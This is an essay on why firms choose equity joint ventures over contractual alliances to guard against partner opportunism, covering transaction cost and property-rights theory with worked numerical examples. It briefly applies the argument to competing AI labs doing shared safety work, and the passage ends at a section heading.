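# Equity joint ventures and contractual alliances as safeguards against partner opportunism, with an application to shared AI safety work

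## The choice between a jointly owned company and a contract

Firms that want to develop technology together can form a contractual alliance or an equity joint venture. In a contractual alliance, independent firms cooperate under an agreement alone. In an equity joint venture, two or more firms set up a separate legal entity, which they own and govern together. Economists and management scholars have studied this choice since the 1980s, and much of their work concerns how easily one partner can exploit the other under each arrangement.

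Suppose two rival firms agree to do research together, each sending capable engineers and opening the relevant part of its technology to the other. Either firm can free ride, which means contributing less than agreed while sharing in the results, for example by quietly keeping its best people at home. Either firm can also study its partner's technology, leave, and build a competing product. Scholars call this an appropriation hazard, the risk that a partner captures the value of knowledge exposed in an alliance. Free riding and taking a partner's knowledge are both forms of opportunism, which means pursuing one's own interest by deceit or by breaking the spirit of an agreement.

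Opportunism, or the fear of it, can harm a joint project even when nobody breaks the letter of the contract. Sampson (2004), in *The Cost of Misaligned Governance in R&D Alliances*, points out that firms afraid of leaks may hold back their best technology and most skilled staff, and that a firm that free rides may prompt its partner to do the same.

Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, now face this question. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026), and the three reportedly hope to launch it by early 2027 (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Any shared safety effort by competing labs, from incident reports to common research, would need a structure that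 the labs can trust with their staff and knowledge.

### Why a contract cannot close every gap

Partners often cannot write an ideal contract, which would state what each must do in every possible situation and set a penalty for any breach high enough that both would comply. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory*, an account of the work of two Nobel laureates in economics, gives two reasons. Partners may be unable to observe one another's actions, and they may be unable to describe actions or events in terms that a court could later verify.

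Research effort is especially hard to observe. A supplier that ships too few parts leaves evidence, but a research team that finds nothing in two years may have shirked or had bad luck. Sampson argues that the link between effort and results in R&D varies so much that firms cannot easily infer a partner's contribution from the results. They also cannot readily assess the partner's inputs, since most of these are knowledge.

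Proof in court is a separate obstacle. Both partners may know that one of them sent its weaker engineers, but a judge who has only their CVs and a clause about "suitably qualified personnel" will find this much harder to establish.

Partners also cannot foresee everything a contract should cover. The economist Herbert Simon used the term bounded rationality to describe people as "intendedly rational, but only limitedly so". They try to act sensibly but cannot gather or process all the information they would need. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) concludes that all complex contracts are incomplete for this reason. The gaps widen when partners have more features to fit together, and when the contract runs longer, because more can happen during it. Sampson contrasts an alliance to customise software for industrial customers, where partners can specify the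 inputs and outputs fairly well, with one to develop next-generation integrated circuits, where they would have to specify something nobody has yet made.

Most gaps in a contract do no harm. Williamson, following the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, treats a contract as a framework, a rough guide that partners depart from in daily work and rely on in court only when relations fail. Gaps cause trouble when an event is unforeseen, the stakes are high and neither partner can easily replace the other, because each partner then gains by interpreting the gap in its own favour.

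Somebody must still decide what happens in such a case, and ownership determines who. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2016) recalls that he and Sanford Grossman set out in 1983 to explain why one firm would buy another rather than contract with it. Their theory rests on residual control rights, the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. If firm A buys firm B, A's owner holds these rights over the assets of both. Hart writes that this is sometimes efficient, but that it is sometimes better to split the rights between several owners. A joint venture can be seen as a way for partners to share these rights over one set of assets while each keeps control of its own business.

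Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged the theory by arguing that parties who can foresee their possible payoffs can, in principle, design a contract that makes up for events they cannot describe in advance. According to an essay on VoxEU, this critique led Hart away from residual control rights in nearly all his recent work. The critique is weaker against Williamson's version, which assumes that people cannot calculate that far ahead.

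### From licence to merger

Firms can choose from a wide range of structures between a simple sale and a full merger. The one-way licence is closest to a sale. One firm lets another use its technology in return for cash, and there is hardly any joint work that either could shirk. In a cross-licence, each firm lets the other use some of its technology. Partners cooperate more closely under a pooling contract. They combine their capabilities for joint R&D and usually share the results, but do not form a separate legal entity. Sampson compares this kind of contractual alliance with the joint venture.

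Partners can also add ownership to a contract. One partner can take a minority equity stake in the other, which is a shareholding too small to give it control. The stake gives the holder an interest in the partner's success without creating a new company. An equity joint venture creates a new company, and each parent holds a residual claim on it, which is a right to a share of what the company is worth after it meets its obligations. An alliance's name does not reliably show whether the partners share ownership. Sheth and Parvatiyar list R&D consortia alongside joint ventures and cross-licences as types of alliance, but a consortium may rest on a contract or on a jointly owned company.

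Merger is at the far end and puts both firms under one owner. Even if common ownership curbs opportunism, partners have reason to stop short of it, because merger weakens the incentives that made the separate firms worth combining. Williamson explains this with a thought experiment in which a buyer acquires a supplier, promises to let it run exactly as before and keep its own earnings, and intervenes only when that benefits both. If the promises held, the merged firm could never do worse than two separate ones, and everything would end up in one giant company. They do not hold, because the buyer now controls the accounts and can shift profit to itself through depreciation charges and internal prices. The supplier's managers, who no longer own the equipment, may also neglect it, and the neglect comes to light late.

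### How the pooling contract and the joint venture differ

Sampson compares the two structures on five points.

| | Pooling contract | Equity joint venture |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Each partner, largely on its own | The partners together, by consensus |
| Who manages daily work | The partner firms | The venture's own managers |
| Who owns the assets | The partner firms | The partner firms and the venture |
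| Cost of setting up | Low | High |
| Type of change it handles best | Local change, which one partner can deal with alone | Change that needs a coordinated response |

Two real agreements illustrate these entries. Ramtron and Fujitsu agreed to develop ferroelectric technologies under a pooling contract, with each firm managing the work at its own site. SICPA Industries and Flex Products instead formed a joint venture, governed by a committee with equal numbers from each firm. Neither firm had to carry out a task unless the committee had approved it unanimously. Each therefore had a veto, which forces partners to agree on strategy but can also delay that agreement.

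Sampson sees the sharpest difference in daily management. When Parlex Corporation and Shanghai Radio Factory formed a venture to make flexible printed circuits, they agreed that the venture would appoint and pay its own general manager. A manager on the venture's payroll has more reason to put its goals ahead of either parent's. This is hierarchical control, in which a board and managers direct the venture through authority rather than agreement between equals. The control is partial because the parents still sit on the board.

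Partners can share many assets under a pooling contract. Ramtron and another partner, ULVAC, each kept the technology they had before their alliance and owned in equal shares whatever either invented during it. But only a joint venture can itself own what the partners contribute. The companies eNote.com and Seafont each paid $250,000 into a venture for a television e-mail service, and the venture could spend the money only on approved items in its business plan. A venture can also employ staff sent by its parents. Sumitomo Metal Industries transferred staff to its venture with Read-Rite, a maker of disk-drive components, and could recall them only if the venture's president and the employee concerned agreed. Such terms stop a parent from withdrawing good staff partway through, but the parent can still send mediocre staff at the start.

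Contracts can also cover staffing, up to a point. ST Microelectronics and Benchmarq Microelectronics each promised at least five employees for a joint team. Each company could easily count the other's employees, but it is harder to judge whether they are the right people for the work.

The two forms therefore adapt differently. If a line of research fails in the second year, each firm in a pooling contract can redirect its own laboratory immediately, but neither can make the other follow. In a joint venture, the board has to agree first, which may take months, but a single decision then redirects everyone. Joint venture partners also tend to leave more terms unwritten, so courts would have less to rely on in a dispute, and the partners usually provide their own procedure for settling one.

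A joint venture costs more to negotiate and administer than a contract, and the extra costs continue after it is set up. Sampson expects boards to slow decisions, internal controls to discourage unusual ideas, and the choice of projects to become political, all of which are serious drawbacks for research.

### Transaction cost economics

The theory behind Sampson's comparison began in 1937, when Ronald Coase asked why a firm makes some things itself and buys others. Textbooks took the division for granted, but Coase thought economists should explain it. They lacked the concept of a transaction cost, which is the cost of arranging and carrying out an exchange, including negotiation, monitoring and enforcement. The idea had little effect for two decades. When economists did take it up, they could find a transaction cost to explain almost anything after the fact, and Williamson concedes that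 this gave the concept a bad name. He responded by counting only the costs that differ between one way of organising an exchange and another, and deriving from them predictions that data could contradict.

The argument assumes both bounded rationality and opportunism, and Williamson defined opportunism as "self-interest seeking with guile". *Transaction Cost Theory* (Cuypers, Hennart, Silverman and Ertug, 2020), a review, explains why the theory needs both assumptions. People with unlimited foresight could write complete contracts that left no room for opportunism. Incomplete contracts would also be enough if people always kept their word, because the parties could agree to settle open questions later.

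Opportunism is the more disputed assumption. Critics such as Sumantra Ghoshal have argued that the assumption is harmful because managers who learn to expect the worst of partners may cheat first. The review replies that the theory requires only that a few people cheat some of the time and that nobody can tell in advance who they will be. Alain Verbeke and Nathan Greidanus offer a milder assumption, bounded reliability, under which most broken commitments come from firms that promised too much or changed their priorities, and comparatively few from planned deceit.

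Partners can fall out even when both are sincere. In a 1993 experiment that the review describes, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave all participants the same testimony from a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver's insurer. They assigned half the participants the role of plaintiff and half the role of defendant. The "plaintiffs" put a fair settlement at nearly double the figure that the "defendants" gave. In a research partnership, one partner may similarly feel cheated while the other believes it has been generous. Partners therefore have reason to agree on a way of settling disputes even if they trust each other's honesty, although heavy penalties will do less against honest disagreement than against fraud.

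Williamson calls the remedy governance, meaning bringing order to a relationship to reduce conflict and realise mutual gain. The two extreme governance structures are markets and hierarchies (firms with a common boss). Markets have strong incentives, because each party keeps what it earns, and weak administrative control, while the reverse is true inside a firm. Courts enforce market contracts closely but mostly leave a firm to settle its internal disputes. Alliances fall between the extremes. Williamson treats them as a distinct hybrid form, while Hennart sees them as institutions that mix prices and hierarchy in varying proportions.

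Williamson's hypothesis of discriminating alignment is that transactions are matched to the governance structure that handles their hazards at the lowest cost. The characteristic of transactions he stresses most is asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value outside the relationship it was made for. A firm that builds test equipment usable only with its partner's machines would lose much of that investment by leaving, and the partner knows it. The firm will therefore look for a credible commitment from the partner, meaning a promise the partner would lose more than it gained by breaking. One way to make a promise credible is to provide a hostage, something of value that a party forfeits if it breaks the promise, such as capital sunk in a joint venture.

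Oxley (2009), in *Appropriability hazards and governance in strategic alliances*, a reprint of a 1997 article, treats specific assets as one example of a wider class of contractual hazards. Gulati and Singh (1998), in *The architecture of cooperation*, draw attention to coordination cost, the effort of dividing joint work and fitting the parts together, which arises even among partners who do not cheat.

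Sampson uses a simple threshold to match an alliance's structure to its opportunism hazard. Let *h* be the level of that hazard, and *h*\* the level at which a pooling contract and a joint venture cost the same. The joint venture's bureaucracy costs roughly the same at any *h*, while losses from opportunism under the contract grow as *h* rises. The contract is therefore cheaper below *h*\* and the joint venture is cheaper above it, though the choice hardly matters close to *h*\*. The argument assumes that whatever makes an alliance hard to write into a contract does not also make a joint venture more bureaucratic. That is debatable, because a project with many partners is hard both to specify in a contract and to govern by consensus.

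The prediction is hard to test because firms do not choose structures at random. If they use joint ventures mainly for their most hazardous projects, ventures may produce poorer results than contracts even where each was the right choice. A raw comparison of success rates therefore cannot show which structure a given pair of partners should use. Such a comparison is subject to selection bias, the error that arises when firms' reasons for choosing a structure also affect the outcome.

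## How shared ownership restrains a partner

This section examines what a partner would lose by cheating, because raw success rates cannot show whether joint ventures curb opportunism. A co-owner that cheats loses part of the venture's value, and perhaps also money or equipment it cannot recover. It also faces a joint board and managers who work for the venture. Partners can obtain some of these restraints by contract, so a joint venture is worth its extra cost only where it restrains them more than a contract would.

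### A share of the damage

Suppose one parent of a joint venture quietly moves its best engineers back to its own laboratory. The parent gains whatever they produce there, but the venture loses value, and the parent bears part of that loss because it owns a share of the venture. No one has to prove a breach or go to court, because the parent's shares lose value whether or not anyone finds out why the work has slowed. A partner that has posted a hostage, by contrast, forfeits it only if somebody detects the breach.

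A simple condition, offered purely as an illustration, combines the two penalties. Cheating does not pay if

*G* ≤ *sD* + *ph*

Here *G* is the cheating partner's private gain, *s* its ownership share, *D* the damage to the venture, *p* the chance of detection and *h* the value of the hostage (not the hazard level in Sampson's threshold).

Suppose a partner would gain 30 by cheating, do 60 of damage to the venture, and forfeit a hostage of 10 if detected, with a one-half chance of detection. With two equal owners, the partner expects to lose 30 through its shares and 5 through the hostage. The total of 35 exceeds its gain, so it keeps its promise. With six equal owners, it expects to lose only 10 + 5 = 15, so cheating is profitable even though the venture loses twice what the partner gains. Cheating is already profitable with three owners, when the expected loss is 25. Certain detection would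 not deter cheating in the six-owner venture, because it would raise the expected loss only to 20. With a one-half chance of detection, each of the six owners would need to post a hostage of 40 for the expected loss to match the gain.

Each additional owner dilutes the residual claim in this way. A shared safety effort has good reason to admit many labs, but the more it admits, the more it must rely on hostages and detection. A body without owners would have no residual claim to rely on. The condition is crude because it treats cheating as a single decision and leaves out reputation and retaliation, which can restrain partners under either structure.

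Equity also adds nothing if a contract already gives each partner the same stake. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, note that a firm can always acquire part of another's verifiable profit by contract, and needs ownership only to gain control over assets. If two partners in a pooling contract already split the income from their patents equally, each bears half of any damage, and switching to half the shares in a company leaves *s* at 0.5. But a firm that works for a fixed fee bears none of the damage, so giving it half the shares would raise its expected loss from cheating by 30 in the example.

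For pure research, shared ownership may restrain a partner little more than a contract would. A venture that hands its findings to its parents to use in their own products may earn little profit itself. A parent that free rides would then lose mainly its share of better findings, and a pooling contract could give it the same share.

### When neither partner can sell its contribution

Hennart (1988), in *A transaction costs theory of equity joint ventures*, argues that firms share ownership instead of paying each other fees because the markets for both partners' contributions may fail at once. He calls the result a link joint venture. It combines assets that each firm can reuse but cannot easily separate from itself and sell, such as one firm's technical know-how and another's knowledge of local customers.

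Joint ownership makes sense only when both firms' contributions are hard to sell. If the know-how alone were hard to sell, its owner could hire the local firm for a fee, run the project and keep the profit. But if both contributions are hard to judge, a firm working for a fee could do its part badly without the other knowing. Joint ownership pays both firms from the profit, so each has a reason to contribute well. One firm could instead buy the other, but Hennart expects firms to avoid this where the acquired business would be costly to manage.

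Hennart's scale joint venture arises instead when the parents want to escape a failing market for some input, but the efficient facility is too large for one of them to own outright. Two manufacturers might share a plant for this reason, even if they bring much the same knowledge to it. Hennart still holds that both partners' contributions matter. In *More Than Intent* (2020), he analyses cooperation between multinationals and small firms using models with two axes, one for the transactional properties of each complementary input.

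Hennart's argument considerably narrows the case for equity. Two firms that contribute hard-to-value expertise may need it, but a firm that supplies only money or standard computing capacity can usually provide these for a price instead.

### Hostages

Partners can also make their promises credible by putting something at risk. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, contrasts these credible commitments with credible threats, such as spare capacity that a firm builds to keep a rival out of its market. Both rest on specialised investments that a firm cannot reverse, but firms use commitments to support an exchange and threats to seek an advantage over a rival.

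Williamson (1985) develops the argument in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* with a model of a buyer and a supplier. The supplier can use general-purpose equipment or special equipment, which is cheaper to run but has no other use. The supplier must invest before the buyer knows what the product will be worth, and the buyer may later cancel the order.

To illustrate his equations, suppose the product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The special equipment costs 10 to install, and making the product with it costs another 30. With general-purpose equipment, the product costs 60. Suppliers compete, so their price just covers their costs on average.

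If the buyer can cancel freely, the price with special equipment is 50. The buyer then takes delivery only half the time, so each delivery must pay for two installations as well as the cost of production. If the buyer instead posts a hostage of 10, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels, the price falls to 40. The buyer then takes delivery whenever the product is worth more than 30, because refusing would save it 40 but forfeit the hostage. This is efficient because production costs 30 once the equipment is in place. The buyer's average gain rises from 12.5 to 14.5, so it benefits from offering the hostage even if nobody can demand one.

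But the supplier may now want the deal to fail. It could keep the hostage by provoking the buyer into cancelling or by finding a technicality. Williamson therefore considers hostages that matter to the giver but are worth little to the holder. He writes that a king who must hand over one of two daughters he loves equally should send the ugly one. The holder then has less reason to contrive a breach.

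Such a hostage can show that a partner is sincere, but it cannot compensate anyone. In the example, if the forfeited 10 were worthless to the supplier, the price would fall only to about 45.5. The buyer's average gain would be 10.8, less than with no hostage at all, because every cancelled order would destroy 10. In Williamson's model, therefore, the hostage can cover the supplier's losses from cancelled orders only if the supplier values it in full. A hostage of little use to its holder works best where a partner forfeits it only for cheating, since a partner deterred from cheating never loses it.

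Partners can avoid part of this dilemma if each invests in assets that are useful mainly within the relationship. Williamson describes these as hostages that the firms never exchange. Each firm keeps its own assets, so the other cannot seize them, but both lose if the relationship ends.

He illustrates this with two firms that sell to each other. Each firm makes its product for 1 and sells it to the other for 2. If the product one firm buys suddenly becomes worth slightly less than 2 to it, that firm would cancel if it were only a buyer. But cancelling would also lose it the profit of 1 on its own sale, so it carries on, and both firms are better off.

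In a joint venture, the capital that the parents invest can also serve as a hostage, but only to the extent that they cannot recover it. The cash that eNote.com and Seafont paid into their venture was hardly a hostage while it sat in the bank, but it became one as the venture spent it on things with little resale value. Buyout rights can also turn a parent's shares into a hostage if they let the other parent buy those shares cheaply after a breach.

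Shared ownership needs particular care when the partners are rivals. Williamson warns that the holder of a hostage has more reason to contrive a breach if it could use its specialised assets to enter the other firm's market. In a venture between competitors, a parent that could continue the research alone may similarly gain by driving the other out.

Partners can post hostages without forming a joint venture, and hostages can restrain members of groups too large for the residual claim to restrain them. Williamson describes a restaurant-style franchise whose outlets serve many travellers. An outlet that cuts quality keeps the savings, while other outlets bear most of the lost business. Some franchisors respond by making each outlet rent its site on a short lease, so that an outlet expelled for poor quality must move and lose what it spent there. Williamson argues that even without a franchisor,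 independent outlets would have reason to hire a common agent to inspect them all and to make every outlet post a hostage. A group of competing firms could likewise combine inspection with deposits by contract, without owning a company together.

### The board

A joint board can stop a parent from using the venture for its own ends. The SICPA and Flex agreement that Sampson quotes required committee decisions to be unanimous, so Flex's members could refuse if SICPA wanted Flex to work on something that helped only SICPA.

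The veto also lets a parent that wants to contribute little keep its obligations small by blocking demanding tasks, without breaching any agreement. It therefore protects better against misuse of the venture than against free riding.

Boards also give the parents information, because directors can question managers and examine the accounts of a single company. This makes cheating easier to detect. Contracts can provide some of this information too. Ramtron and ULVAC set up a joint committee, which met when necessary, of their project leaders and one other member from each firm. ST Microelectronics and Benchmarq each had to appoint a coordinator, called the "Champion", and route all communications for the joint team through that person. This keeps communication orderly, but it also lets each firm filter what the other learns about its staff and their work.

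Better information restrains a partner only if detection leads to a loss. Raising the chance of detection from one half to certainty adds 5 to a cheating partner's expected loss if its hostage is worth 10, and 20 if it is worth 40. Partners that pay for a board and close reporting but put nothing at stake may detect cheating sooner without deterring it.

### Managers and staff

In a pooling contract, the people doing the joint work usually remain on a parent's payroll, so they have good reason to leave if the parent needs them elsewhere. The joint venture agreement between Read-Rite and Sumitomo Metal Industries weakened this incentive. Sumitomo was to supply most of the people who ran the venture day to day, and they were to become the venture's own employees as soon as practicable.

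Requiring both the venture's president and the employee to agree to a recall protects the venture, because either person alone might side with Sumitomo. An employee who hoped for promotion at Sumitomo might be glad to return, but the president could refuse. The protection is weaker if the president also came from Sumitomo and expects to go back.

Who controls the venture's business also matters. Parlex and Shanghai Radio Factory gave their venture's general manager authority to set its prices and sales strategy and to sign contracts on its behalf. The manager could therefore make many decisions without first asking a parent whose interests might differ. The general manager and the deputy consulted each other on major issues.

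Hart and Moore offer an explanation of why such terms can change behaviour. In their theory, an owner's essential power is to exclude others from an asset. Workers who need the asset to be productive act partly in the owner's interest, because they will later have to bargain with the owner for access. By this reasoning, engineers whose work depends on a venture's equipment will consider the wishes of the venture's managers. If they expect to return to a parent's laboratory in two years, they will consider the parent's wishes too.

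### The property-rights objection

The theory that explains why a venture's staff are loyal also provides the most serious argument against joint ownership. Hart and Moore use the example of a yacht. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer, and the skill is useful only on that yacht. The parties cannot agree on a price in advance, so they bargain after the chef has learned the cuisine, and everyone whose consent is needed gets an equal share.

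If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the consent of both the skipper and the customer, and receives a third of 240, or 80. The chef therefore does not learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef can do without the skipper, who is easy to replace. The chef then receives half, or 120, and learns the cuisine. Joint ownership by the skipper and the customer, with a veto for each, would bring the chef's share back to 80. Each additional veto lets one more person demand part of the return on somebody else's effort.

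Gattai and Natale (2014), in *Joint Ventures and the Property Rights Theory of the Firm*, explain that a party's bargaining power depends on what it could earn if talks failed. A sole owner could still use the asset, so it has more reason to invest in skills that make the asset productive. Under joint ownership with mutual vetoes, neither party could use the asset alone. Compared with sole ownership, this reduces one party's incentive to invest without increasing the other's, so joint ownership is never the best choice in the standard model developed by Grossman, Hart and Moore.

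Property-rights theorists also complain that transaction cost economics is vague about why common ownership should reduce opportunism. *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm* objects that Williamson never spells out the mechanism, or the exact costs of bringing a transaction inside a firm. The complaint has some force, because shared ownership restrains partners only through particular terms on money, information and staff, and a joint board does not in itself make them honest.

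The property-rights model also has a weakness. Hart and Holmstrom (2002), in *Theory of Firm Scope*, note that it assumes the parties can complete an incomplete contract later. In the model they then bargain efficiently, so ownership affects how they divide the gains and what they invest beforehand, but not how well they work together afterwards. Williamson puts most weight on what happens after signing, when partners may haggle, conceal facts or let a useful adjustment fail. If most of the losses occur then, a structure that makes partners settle their differences may be worthwhile even if it reduces investment somewhat. Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, adds that the Hart and Moore model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do, which is a problem when the owners are two companies.

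Blonski and Herbold (2024), in *Partnerships based on Joint Ownership*, turn the transaction-cost reply into a formal model. In their example, one partner chooses a low, medium or high level of investment, and the other only decides whether to stay. The two then bargain, and the investor receives what he could earn elsewhere plus half of the remaining gain, less the cost of his investment. He may also be able to spend money on making the asset more valuable outside the partnership, which they call rent-seeking.

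| Investor's choice | Joint surplus | His payoff if both own the asset | His payoff if he alone owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low investment | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Medium investment | 16 | 6 | 9 |
| High investment | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| Rent-seeking | 11 | 6 | 10 |

When rent-seeking is not an option, the property-rights argument holds. A sole owner chooses medium investment, for a surplus of 16, while a joint owner chooses low investment, for a surplus of 14. When rent-seeking is possible, the sole owner prefers it and the surplus falls to 11. The joint owner still chooses low investment, so joint ownership now produces the larger surplus. Joint ownership stops a partner from wasting money to strengthen his position outside the partnership, although it does not get him to invest well.

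The result changes again if the partnership can last. In the version with rent-seeking, partners who broke up would lose 8 in every period under either form of ownership, because their surplus would fall from 17 to 9. Under joint ownership, they would also have to haggle over the asset before either could use it, which gives them another reason to keep cooperating. Blonski and Herbold show that joint ownership provides the strongest incentives when partners are patient and renegotiation costs would prevent them from reallocating the assets efficiently after a break-up. A buyout right that is easy to use would lower those costs and weaken the restraint.

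The argument most relevant to joint research concerns how ownership affects the sharing of know-how. Gattai and Natale review a model by Rosenkranz and Schmitz in which two partners work with an asset such as a patent, and each decides how much to teach the other about using it. If either may use the patent alone, teaching a partner improves that partner's position in later bargaining, so both teach less. If each can veto the patent's use, neither can use it without the other's consent, so teaching is safer. In a later version of the model, the partners own the patent jointly at first and divide the rights once they have shared what they know.

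Nearly all of this work is theoretical, and Gattai and Natale found few attempts to test the property-rights models against data. Still, the models suggest that mutual vetoes suit projects whose main danger is that partners will withhold knowledge or prepare to leave with it, but are less suitable when success depends on one firm spending heavily on skills or equipment that it could not use without the other's permission. The Rosenkranz and Schmitz result also depends on the veto being able to keep the asset out of use. A veto can stop a partner from licensing a patent, but not from using a technique its engineers have already learned.

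## Matching the structure to asset specificity and uncertainty

A joint venture's restraints cost money and slow decisions, so partners should accept them only where the hazards are large enough. Partners can judge this with the model in *Comparative Economic Organization* (Williamson, 1991), which compares how well markets, hybrids and hierarchies cope when circumstances change after the parties have signed.

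### Two kinds of adaptation

Sometimes each party can respond to a change on its own. When petrol prices rose sharply in 2008, car makers began to invest in alternative-energy vehicles without anyone directing them to. Williamson calls this autonomous adaptation. The economist Friedrich Hayek admired markets for this, because firms can learn most of what they need to know from prices.

Other changes require several parties to adjust together. The organisation theorist Chester Barnard thought managers were good at coordinating these adjustments. In a 2012 handbook chapter, Steven Tadelis and Williamson give the example of Boeing's 787 Dreamliner. In late 2007, Boeing's outside suppliers were absorbed in their own problems and neglected the aircraft as a whole. Serious delays followed, and Boeing bought the fuselage supplier in the summer of 2009.

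The three structures differ in how well they handle each kind of change, and Williamson attributes this to their incentives, controls and the law that applies to them.

| | Market | Hybrid | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive intensity (how far each side keeps its own profit) | Strong | Intermediate | Weak |
| Administrative control | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
| Contract law | Courts apply the terms and award damages | The contract is a flexible framework | Courts leave disputes to management |
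| Autonomous adaptation | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Coordinated adaptation | Poor | Fair | Good |

These features depend on one another. An independent supplier that keeps whatever it saves will work hard to cut costs, but for the same reason it will resist a change that helps the buyer at the supplier's expense. A division manager who does not keep the division's profit has less reason to resist. Weak incentives inside a firm are therefore partly deliberate. Tadelis and Williamson call the combination of strong incentives and strong control a recipe for conflict, because each side would have to obey orders that reduced its own earnings. The law must also support managers' control, because they could not direct a coordinated response if any division that disliked an order could take it to court.

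Williamson (2005), in *The Economics of Governance*, illustrates the hybrid with a 32-year coal contract between the Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company. If events made the terms unfair to one company, both had to act promptly and in good faith to correct them. The company that complained had to support its claim with data, and the dispute went to arbitration if the two could not agree within 60 days. Such clauses allow more adjustment than a simple sale would. But arbitration is expensive and can handle only a limited range of disturbances, so a hierarchy is better when changes are very large.

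### The cost curves

Williamson plots the cost of governing a transaction against *k*, an index of asset specificity. The curves are *M*(*k*) for the market, *X*(*k*) for the hybrid and *H*(*k*) for the hierarchy.

At *k* = 0, either party can replace the other without loss. A manager to coordinate them would add bureaucracy and achieve nothing, so the market is cheapest and the hierarchy most expensive:

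*M*(0) < *X*(0) < *H*(0)

As *k* rises, the parties depend more on each other and have more need to adapt together. Costs rise under every structure, but fastest in the market and slowest in the hierarchy. In terms of slopes:

*M*′ > *X*′ > *H*′ > 0

For example, three invented cost lines meet these conditions: *M* = 1 + 3*k* for the market, *X* = 3 + 1.5*k* for the hybrid and *H* = 6 + 0.5*k* for the hierarchy. The market and the hybrid both cost 5 at *k* = 1.33, and the hybrid and the hierarchy both cost 7.5 at *k* = 3. The market is therefore cheapest below 1.33, the hybrid between 1.33 and 3, and the hierarchy above 3. Without hybrids, firms would switch directly from market to hierarchy at *k* = 2, where each costs 7. The hybrid costs 6 there, so it saves 1. That is its largest saving, which falls to zero at either end of its range.

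The best structure may depend on sunk costs, which a supplier cannot recover, as well as on asset specificity. In a more recent model from *Markets, Contracts, or Firms?* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2024), suppliers own the assets and compete in an ordinary market if sunk costs are low. If sunk costs are high, at most one supplier is active, and the best structure depends on asset specificity only in this case.

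### Where the joint venture overtakes the contract

A single hybrid curve does not distinguish a contractual alliance from an equity joint venture. Williamson classed joint ventures as hybrids in 1985, along with franchising, according to SIOE, a scholarly society for institutional and organisational economics. Within the hybrid range, however, the contractual alliance is closer to the market, while the joint venture, which has its own board and managers, is closer to the hierarchy.

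Suppose that *X* describes only the contractual alliance, and that a joint venture costs *J* = 4 + *k*. The joint venture costs more to set up than the contract, but its costs rise more slowly as *k* increases. Each structure is now cheapest at some values of *k*, as these four values show.

| *k* | Market | Contractual alliance | Joint venture | Hierarchy | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 6.5 | Market |
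| 1.5 | 5.5 | 5.25 | 5.5 | 6.75 | Contractual alliance |
| 2.5 | 8.5 | 6.75 | 6.5 | 7.25 | Joint venture |
| 5 | 16 | 10.5 | 9 | 8.5 | Hierarchy |

The contract and the joint venture cost the same at *k* = 2, which is the joint venture's extra fixed cost (1) divided by how much more the contract's cost rises than the venture's per unit of *k* (0.5). This is Sampson's threshold *h*\* when only asset specificity varies. Her hazard level *h* also covers work that is hard to specify or observe.

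The joint venture also replaces some mergers. At *k* = 3.5, firms would merge if a contract were the only alternative, but they can form a joint venture instead because hierarchy is cheapest only above *k* = 4.

However, a small increase in the joint venture's fixed cost would eliminate the range in which it is the cheapest structure. If that cost rose from 4 to 4.5, the joint venture's line would cross those of the contract and the hierarchy at the same point, *k* = 3. In this model, partners with a moderate hazard should therefore own a company together only if its bureaucratic costs are low enough.

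### What uncertainty does

Asset specificity would do little harm if nothing changed, because the parties could agree on all the terms at the start. Uncertainty creates the need to adapt, and Williamson argued in 1991 that frequent disturbances hurt hybrids most. A firm in a market can respond alone, and a manager in a hierarchy can give an order, but partners in a hybrid need each other's consent to change their joint plans. Each disturbance also gives a partner another chance to demand better terms.

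In the example above, one of the two kinds of alliance is cheapest from *k* = 1.33 to *k* = 4. If disturbances raise the cost of both kinds by 0.5 relative to the market and the hierarchy, that range shrinks to between 1.67 and 3. If they raise it by 1, the range disappears, and firms should either trade at arm's length or merge.

Foss (2007), in *"Disturbances" in Transaction Cost Economics*, finds this argument sketchy, objecting that the frequency of disturbances should not matter if partners can anticipate them. Two firms can deal with monthly changes in the price of electricity by writing a formula into their contract, but one unexpected discovery that makes half of their research plan pointless could do much more damage.

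The size of the disturbance matters as well. Williamson expects a partner to stop cooperating and insist on the letter of the contract when it would gain more by doing so than the discounted value of continuing the relationship. If future cooperation is worth 20 to a partner, it will probably compromise in a dispute worth 5, but it may not in a dispute worth 30. Frequent small surprises may therefore be less dangerous to an alliance than one large one.

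Uncertainty can favour either the contract or the joint venture, depending on the kind of change partners expect. Contracts work better when surprises are local, and joint ventures work better when surprises affect everyone's work, so uncertainty can move *h*\* in either direction.

Tadelis and Williamson model formally how uncertainty and specificity combine. In their model, a buyer and a supplier face costly renegotiation only if a disturbance occurs and the buyer cannot find another supplier, so the expected cost depends on the product of these two probabilities. Their numerical example compares only markets and hierarchies, and the hierarchy is better once this product exceeds 0.5.

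Uncertainty alone is a poor guide to the right structure. If the supplier is 80% likely to be irreplaceable and a disturbance is 50% likely, the product of the two probabilities is 0.4 and the market is better. Raising the chance of a disturbance to 75% brings the product to 0.6, so the hierarchy is better. But if the supplier is only 40% likely to be irreplaceable, the market is better even when a disturbance is certain.

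The same example shows why firms should choose a structure and a payment scheme together. When the product is 0.2, the supplier bears 80% of its production costs under the best market contract but only 20% under the best arrangement inside a hierarchy. Bearing the costs gives the supplier a reason to save money but also to haggle over changes. A joint venture that gave its managers large bonuses for cutting their own unit's costs might similarly lose some of the cooperation it was set up to obtain.

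### How institutions shift the curves

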